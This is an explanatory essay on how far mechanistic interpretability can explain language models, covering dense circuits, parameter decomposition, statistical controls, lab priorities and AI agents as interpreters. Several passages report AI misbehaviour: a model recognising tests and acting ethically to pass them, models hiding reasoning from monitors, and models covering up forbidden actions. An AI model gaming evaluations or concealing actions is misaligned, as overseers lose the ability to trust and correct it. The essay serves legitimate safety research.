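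If trained networks used such designs, a list of what activates a neuron would look random. Such designs are possible in theory, but there is less evidence that training produces them. One well-known toy model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its advantage to a side effect of the architecture, which mixed a little of the other inputs into each target. When they removed the mixing, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the rest. However, Adler and Shavit cite later work in which one of their techniques emerged in small networks through ordinary training.

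The best evidence of crowding in a real language model is the harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" that Turner and colleagues found. But crowding alone can't determine whether a circuit is legible, because the circuits for copying and line breaking are legible in models that do thousands of other things.

Researchers can test the effect of crowding by training a network on one task alone, as Adhikari did with names, but some tasks are hard to learn that way. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a 16-bit parity task together with the four simpler tasks that make it up, and 27 learned the 16-bit task. Of 40 networks trained on the 16-bit task alone, none learned it within two billion examples. A skill that depends on simpler skills may be impractical to learn without them, so researchers may have no single-task version of the circuit to compare.

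### Little pressure to be tidy

Crowding and a lack of pressure to be tidy would both produce dense circuits. One way to tell them apart is to give a network plenty of room and see whether it becomes tidy. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, did this with the pair problem, typically using 100 features, three of them present at a time. In the trained networks, every neuron read every feature and contributed to every output, unlike in the design by Hänni and colleagues, where each neuron reads only some of the features. This was true even when there was one neuron for each pair, which is enough for a perfect and completely tidy solution.

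The dense circuit turned out to have a short description. Each neuron gives every feature one of two weights, for example 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random. For any pair of features, this sorts the neurons into four classes. With a constant of 0.05 added before the ReLU and no other features present, their activations are:

| Features present | Both weights positive (A) | Only the first positive (B) | Only the second positive (C) | Both negative (D) | 4 × (A + D − B − C) |
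|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the right answer. Other features add noise, which averages out over the many neurons in each class. Spreading the computation across many neurons therefore helps, and training did not penalise the network for being dense.

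Newgas did use weight decay, which also helped to clean up the modular addition network. But weight decay usually penalises the squares of the weights, which can favour spreading an effect across several weights. A single weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while four weights of 0.25 with the same combined effect add only 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Weight decay removes what a network doesn't need, such as memorised answers, but doesn't necessarily concentrate what remains.

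Michaud and colleagues used a different penalty on the parity networks, one that adds up the overall size of each neuron's weights, unsquared, and so pushes entire neurons to zero. After further training with this penalty on the first family's nine-bit task, the connections became sparse. The researchers could then remove more neurons, but they could no longer recover the other family's task at all. The first task therefore didn't need the dense wiring. Because the extra training covered only that task, it remains unclear whether a network could perform both with sparse connections.

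Comparing sparse and ordinary models tests this reason on real text. Of Drori's two matched story models, the one trained with few connections had a much larger share of weights with a reliable short description. This is good experimental evidence that the training procedure affects legibility. But limiting connections lowers accuracy at a given size. Tidy circuits take up more room, so the two reasons are linked in practice.

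*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a vivid example of a tidy and an untidy network with the same behaviour. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour, so each neuron's activity over all inputs can also be viewed as a picture. The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second, which had the same layers but started from new random weights, to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the standard training method.

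The two networks produce skulls that look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing any single weight distorts the picture with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, because the network handles one regularity with several disconnected pieces, and these pieces affect things they should not.

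This shows that good performance doesn't guarantee orderly internals. The cause of the difference is less clear, because the bred network grew from simpler ones, had no fixed target and passed through many rounds of human choice. For language models, the evidence is only an analogy, supported by examples. GPT-3, for instance, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that the objects affected the arithmetic, but nobody traced the circuits involved.

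### Several mechanisms for the same job

Redundant parts do not by themselves make a circuit hard to explain. Ordinary models have several induction heads, and one rule describes what they do. The redundant parts in the name circuit are more varied, and some of its heads make the right answer less likely. The table does not show this difference between copying and choosing a name. It also does not show how often models use each circuit, and they probably use the copying circuit more because repetition is so common in text.

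Redundancy clearly weakens the usual tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output is still always right when B is switched off, so A alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. The same is true of B alone, and of A and B together. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B.

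Two further experiments distinguish the candidate circuits. If researchers force A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit with only B would output 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts both results. The paper points out that this works because the two pathways are known in advance. In a large network, where a backup may become active only in some contexts, finding interventions that separate the pathways is an open problem.

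Many experiments have found redundancy in language models, including the backup heads in GPT-2 and the alternative layers for recalling facts. These findings support the claim that redundancy can mislead researchers about which parts matter. They give less support to the claim that redundancy makes a circuit impossible to describe, since the full description in the toy example is only slightly longer than the incomplete ones.

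### The wrong units

This reason has some of the clearest evidence, because researchers can change how they describe a model without changing its weights. Using logarithms made modular multiplication look orderly, and using a curve gave a simpler description of the character count in Claude Haiku 3.5. Newgas's networks look like a dense web when researchers list the connections, but not when they sort the neurons into four classes.

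A failure to find good units can't rule out this explanation. Researchers have found no good units for the early layers that look up an athlete's sport, but they can't show that none exist. Kumar and colleagues tested the simplest version of this objection to their own result. They looked at the trained skull network along its main directions of variation instead of its neurons, and changed its weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disordered, while the bred network still varied in meaningful ways. A more complicated change of units could still reveal some order in the trained network.

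Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better units in the weights instead of the activations. The idea, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises it, is that training writes mechanisms into the weights, so researchers should look for them there. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, recovered known mechanisms in toy models this way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

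W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can overlap as features do in superposition. A second network estimates how important each piece is at every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the pieces so that only a few are important at once.

The main safeguard is that the model must keep working when the pieces judged unimportant are weakened in any combination. If they were only switched off all together, two important pieces could cancel each other out and pass as unimportant. Nobody can try every combination, so the method tries random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones. This addresses the kind of problem Drori found, in which a circuit works only because everything else is off.

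The model ended up with 9,972 pieces in use, of which 205 on average were important at any one token. The pieces tended to be active on coherent kinds of text, and those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. For example, one piece responds to some forms of "to be" and interacts with another to detect "it" followed by such a verb. If this holds for larger models, heads are sometimes the wrong unit too, and attention circuits may look untidy partly because researchers describe them one head at a time.

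It is less certain how completely the pieces describe the model. Bushnaq and colleagues measured its loss with different pieces kept, and worked out how early in its training the original model had reached the same loss:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training at which the original had the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
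| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The most damaging combinations did much more harm. A 20-step search changed the predictions moderately, but a 160-step search ruined them. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable, though they don't claim to have reached the right level of resistance.

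The pieces also may not shorten the description if length is measured by how many numbers it contains. In this model, a piece of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers and a piece of an MLP matrix 3,840, so the 9,972 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. The model itself has about 28 million weights outside its token vectors. The description is simpler in that few pieces matter at once and many have a recognisable role, though some still seem to have two unrelated roles, depending on the sign of their input. The pieces gave a better balance of accuracy and sparsity than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training goal.

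### Easy cases and misleading tools

Researchers sometimes choose cases because they look simple. Gao and colleagues say they chose their published circuits this way, and Lindsey and colleagues present their graphs as successes. Such selection must make language models look easier to explain than they are. But it can't explain the whole difference, because the Google DeepMind team also picked a simple task, with one-word answers and only three possible sports, and couldn't explain how the model did it.

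The choice of prompts matters as well as the task. The user testingthewaters argues that the texts used to produce Goodfire's findings are of "paramount importance", because researchers began this work to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. One test the user proposes is to invent a random process with hidden states, show the model a list of observations from it, and ask for the next one. Another uses glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that make models behave strangely. The post gives a reason to doubt that Goodfire's findings hold on such texts, but it contains no experiment to show that they don't.

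Narrow prompts can make a circuit seem simpler than it is. In most of the pairs of task variants that Rai and colleagues compared, at least one variant's circuit failed on the other. But narrow prompts don't explain why a few of the best-understood circuits seem simple, because those circuits have already passed tests on unfamiliar text. Induction heads work on random tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that "@@" would disturb the character count.

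A more basic worry is that some tools find structure where there is none. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper cites work in which several methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, produced plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. In Sam Marks's partial test, by contrast, the features from a randomised model were mostly patternless.

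A theoretical result helps explain why random networks can look meaningful. Hänni and colleagues proved that when few features are present at once, a linear readout from a wide enough MLP layer with random weights can detect whether both features in any pair are present. Training a readout that detects such a combination therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute it.

The remedy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the real one, the evidence against chance is

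p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

If 7 of 100 random copies score as well as the trained model, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. In one experiment, readouts trained on the layers of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. In another experiment, readouts predicted the location of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. Much of the information was already in the token vectors. Random layers degraded it, while the trained layers slightly improved on it, and by the last layers the difference from the random copies was clear. The second result passes the test, but the effect is much smaller than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

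The circuit result most like the dead salmon comes from Drori's nonsensical pronoun task, where pruning produced a small circuit that there was no reason to expect in the model. These experiments show that misleading tools can explain why some circuits seem understandable. Misleading tools cannot explain the failures, because a tool that finds neat pictures everywhere should have found one for the athletes too. They also cannot explain why some descriptions, such as that of the bracket circuit, correctly predict the intact model's mistakes.

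## What the cases imply for understanding a whole model

Explaining one circuit is far less than understanding the whole model. How much the known circuits help depends on why researchers want to understand the model. Some want an account of every computation it performs. Others want to explain specific behaviours, such as giving a false answer or breaking a rule. Others want assurance that it contains no dangerous mechanism, such as one that would make it sabotage its operators' work under some rare condition.

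A legible circuit directly helps explain a chosen behaviour. For example, the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model explains why the model closes very long lists incorrectly, and the researchers could test this explanation without understanding the rest of the model.

Assurance is different because it requires a claim about every part of the model. Finding 99 circuits harmless is little evidence about the hundredth, especially if researchers chose the 99 because they looked easy to explain. A dangerous mechanism could be inactive on every prompt they have tried, or consist of parts that look ordinary one at a time. Even on Cammarata's optimistic estimate, people don't yet understand 2% to 4% of neuron poles, and these could be part of a mechanism nobody has noticed.

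A complete account would provide assurance if someone could search it for dangerous mechanisms. But such an account is a long way off, since even Turner and colleagues' one-layer model has tens of millions of helpful virtual weights. Researchers may be able to avoid explaining everything a model does if they can prove that it never produces a certain kind of output.

### Several explanations for one network

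Even with unlimited labour, researchers might not arrive at a single account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation of a network's behaviour would meet the field's usual standards. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer every time. From these they derived 25 distinct logic-gate explanations, all exactly consistent with the neurons' activations.

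They also worked in the opposite direction, by starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, and they tried two:

| Inputs | A or B | not both | Both of these hold | B without A | A without B | Either of these holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
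| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth and seventh columns are the same, so the two algorithms always agree on the answer, but their intermediate steps differ. To test whether the network uses an algorithm, the researchers matched each intermediate step to a group of neurons. They then changed the step in the algorithm and the activations of the matching neurons, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different ways of matching steps to neurons.

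This result limits what researchers can conclude from a passed test, but further interventions can sometimes distinguish between the explanations, as in the toy network with two redundant nodes. XOR is also an unusually simple behaviour, with only four basic cases. A circuit that has to predict a language model's behaviour on thousands of varied texts has many more chances to fail.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether researchers should accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the behaviour, adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. Accepting any useful explanation is reasonable for chosen behaviours but riskier for assurance, because two explanations that match on every tested input may give different predictions for an untested one, or for how the model will change with further training.

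### How hard the search is

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and each can be inside or outside a circuit, which makes 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can't test them all, so they use shortcuts, such as ranking parts of the model by their estimated effect.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied whether better shortcuts could remove the problem. They proved that many versions of the search are intractable for MLPs, meaning that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time. Many remain intractable even if an approximate answer will do, but some more modest searches are tractable.

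These worst-case results guarantee that any fast method will fail on some networks, but trained networks may be much easier, and researchers have found useful circuits in them. The results matter more for claims that a circuit is the smallest possible or that no other circuit exists. Assurance depends on such claims, and a shortcut that worked on the last ten tasks can't guarantee them on the next one.

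### Proofs as a measure of understanding

A proof about a network's behaviour can measure how well someone understands the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list and proved lower limits on the models' accuracy, using 102 proof strategies.

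The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the work grows quickly. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. Knowledge of the mechanism can shorten the proof. If an attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to, the proof can check these two properties instead of whole lists. A proof that only has to consider numbers three at a time has 64³ cases, or about 262,000.

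Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter limits. A proof's length and tightness together therefore measure how much an explanation captures, because a proof based on a vague explanation must be either long or loose.

The main obstacle to short proofs was unstructured error. A trained matrix is roughly a simple pattern plus many small deviations that follow no rule. Suppose that 100 deviations each change the right answer's lead by at most 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1. But a short proof that doesn't check them individually has to allow for the worst case, in which they all reduce the lead, by a total of 1. If the right answer normally leads by 0.5, the model will almost never make a mistake, but the short proof can't rule one out. Checking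 every deviation would solve this but make the proof long again. These worst-case allowances also compound as the number of layers grows.

For the same reason, Yip and colleagues could prove only a loose limit on their modular addition network's error, even though their explanation was good. Language models have far more of these deviations, and nobody has defined "dangerous" formally enough for a proof to use it in place of "gives the wrong number".

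The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, is looking for estimates instead of proofs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to follow a model's training, detect structure as training adds it, and use that structure to estimate how often the finished model would fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

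Ordinary testing often misses rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically in one conversation out of a million, 100,000 test conversations will reveal no failure about 90% of the time. An estimate based on the learned algorithm could in principle detect the risk without an example of failure. It also wouldn't require assuming the worst about every unexplained deviation. But an estimate can be wrong, and training a model against a flawed one might teach the model to fail in ways the estimate doesn't detect. Winer presents the plan as a hope that depends on tools ARC is still developing.

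### The case against reverse-engineering

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that the whole programme is misguided because language models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components connected by many weak nonlinear links. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists don't trace single molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. People often can't explain their own choices either, such as why they picked one parking space over the next.

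Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that an advanced model can be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. The model's weights take up terabytes, and a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or a kilobyte. If so much compression were possible, they argue, developers could presumably have built a far simpler model in the first place.

The known circuits support part of this objection. A table of arbitrary facts can't be compressed much, whatever units researchers use. But an explanation doesn't have to fit in one person's memory to be useful. No programmer remembers all the code of an operating system, but programmers still find faults in it by reading the relevant part. The objection is therefore much stronger against a complete account that one person could grasp than against explanations of particular behaviours.

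Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that compression loses the edge cases, where simple rules fail and where the risks often are. The evidence is mixed. The short description of the bracket circuit did predict an edge case. But describing a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 as linking the two halves of a year does not indicate that the head attends strongly only up to 1986. A description of the actual computation can reveal edge cases that a summary of what a part usually does tends to hide. Most descriptions of neurons are still such summaries.

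Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott point to the field's record, describing the returns as "roughly nonexistent". One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that seemed to matter most to a model, but a 2020 study found that the highlights barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on another dataset. In a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, researchers took months to find a group of parts involved in one task, and those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

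That criticism dates from May 2025, and it is now too harsh as a judgement on the science. Later that year, researchers correctly predicted how the models would fail on unusual inputs from their accounts of the character-counting and bracket circuits. Neither result made a deployed model safer, though, so the criticism is more justified when applied to practical returns.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers find the pattern for a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it, without tracing how the model computes it. This can help control chosen behaviours, but someone has to think of the property first, so it doesn't provide assurance about mechanisms nobody has thought to look for.

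### Two laboratories change direction

The Google DeepMind team that had tried to explain fact recall came to share some of these doubts. In the 2025 interview with Wiblin, excerpted in the forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said "I just don't see a realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

The team set out its reasons that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The obstacles it lists to near-complete reverse-engineering include superposition, self-repair, and persistent approximation errors in sparse autoencoders. Models also increasingly work through long chains of thought, tool calls and conversations, which makes the algorithm to be explained far more complicated than the one behind a single prediction. Inherently interpretable models had made some progress, but the team saw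 no sign that they would become cheap enough for the most capable systems.

The team came to distrust internal measures of progress through its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it tried to reduce approximation error without knowing what a given error implied about how useful the features were. It learned more from testing concrete predictions. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team now recommends choosing a task whose result would show real progress and trying simple methods first.

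Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. They found this direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

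The audit shows that researchers can do useful work with very partial understanding. It also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for working at a higher level, since it involved no circuit. It couldn't show that 8% was the true rate, because the intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

The Google DeepMind team doesn't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering will succeed, but regards it as one bet among several and thinks it too should be judged by results on tasks. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely foresee how the most important breakthroughs will matter. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to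 improving a metric, and warns that a tool that puts a model's internal states into words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. The Google DeepMind team had partly anticipated this criticism. It warned that researchers can overfit to a task, and it accepts tests of understanding as tasks, such as predicting what an intervention will do.

Anthropic's interpretability team had pursued full decomposition for longer and more prominently than any other team. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that full decomposition was no longer the team's main focus. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also studying models at other levels of abstraction.

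One reason is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more urgent to monitor a model's activations directly.

Models have also misbehaved in ways that need investigating, such as carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

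These reasons concern urgency and would apply even if full decomposition were possible in ten years. The Google DeepMind team's reasons were partly technical, including disappointment with the results so far. Both laboratories now prioritise explaining chosen behaviours, which often requires only partial understanding. Monitoring brings them somewhat closer to assurance, but a monitor can detect only patterns its designers have learned to recognise.

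### Those who still want a complete account

Some researchers have not lowered their ambitions. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, has defended ambitious interpretability as a long-term bet, arguing that a deep understanding is more likely to carry over when models change. Bushnaq and colleagues had a similar aim when they decomposed a language model's weights.

Cammarata makes the most optimistic case. He argues that if neurons are readable as they are, researchers can return to the field's original approach, which he calls "rapid normal science". They would look at neurons and circuits, watch data flow through them, and have AI agents run many experiments to test explanations.

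His best evidence that a whole network can become familiar in this way is the retrained version of InceptionV1, which Cammarata calls the first non-trivial neural network that he feels he mostly understands. An image classifier is far simpler than a language model, and someone can feel they understand it without being able to predict its mistakes. It is still a good test case. Other researchers could write down what Cammarata's explanations imply about unusual images and check how often the network behaves as predicted.

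### Can AI agents do the explaining?

A complete account of a model would take more work than people could do by hand, so those who want one place much of their hope in AI agents. A benchmark that Khan and colleagues published in June 2026 partly tests whether agents can do this work. It contains 84 circuits with 163 components, all in small transformers built to carry out known programs, so the researchers know what each component does and the agents can't rely on published explanations.

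In one circuit, the model has to report what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP layer marks every "x", and an attention head then averages the marks. The agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a role and tests it with ablation or patching. If the test refutes the proposal, it tries again. Four models achieved the following scores:

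| Model | Right type of role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Overall task identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look. There are only five types of role, and 72 of the 163 components have the same one, so an agent that always gave that answer would score 44%. High scores for identifying the task are also weak evidence that an agent understood the mechanism, because it could often guess the task from the examples of inputs and outputs. The most informative measure is the quality of the descriptions, scored as the lower of two AI judges' ratings. The judges agreed well with people on a sample. By this measure, the best agent earned only 59% of the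 available credit.

The models usually had more trouble testing hypotheses than coming up with them. The stronger models mostly based their hypotheses on what they had observed. Testing failed when their plans didn't fully test the hypothesis, their code didn't run, or they never settled the question. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests but had the most trouble running code, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code most reliably. Newer models will probably do better, and the code errors look like the easiest failures to fix. Incomplete tests are a more serious problem, because an agent that doesn't properly test its hypothesis can produce a convincing but wrong explanation.

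The benchmark was also easier than the real task because the agents were given the circuits, which had about two components on average and at most ten. GPT-5.4 explained six of the ten components in Llama-3-8B's addition circuit correctly and three partly, though published work on the circuit may have helped it. The benchmark doesn't test whether agents can work out how thousands of neurons combine, the problem that researchers got stuck on with fact recall.

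Small error rates also compound over a large model. Suppose an agent describes each component correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would describe a circuit of ten components without a mistake about 35% of the time, and one of 100 components about 0.003% of the time. For a chosen behaviour, researchers can catch such mistakes by testing what the explanation predicts. A complete account would need equally good tests for every part of the model and for how the parts work together.
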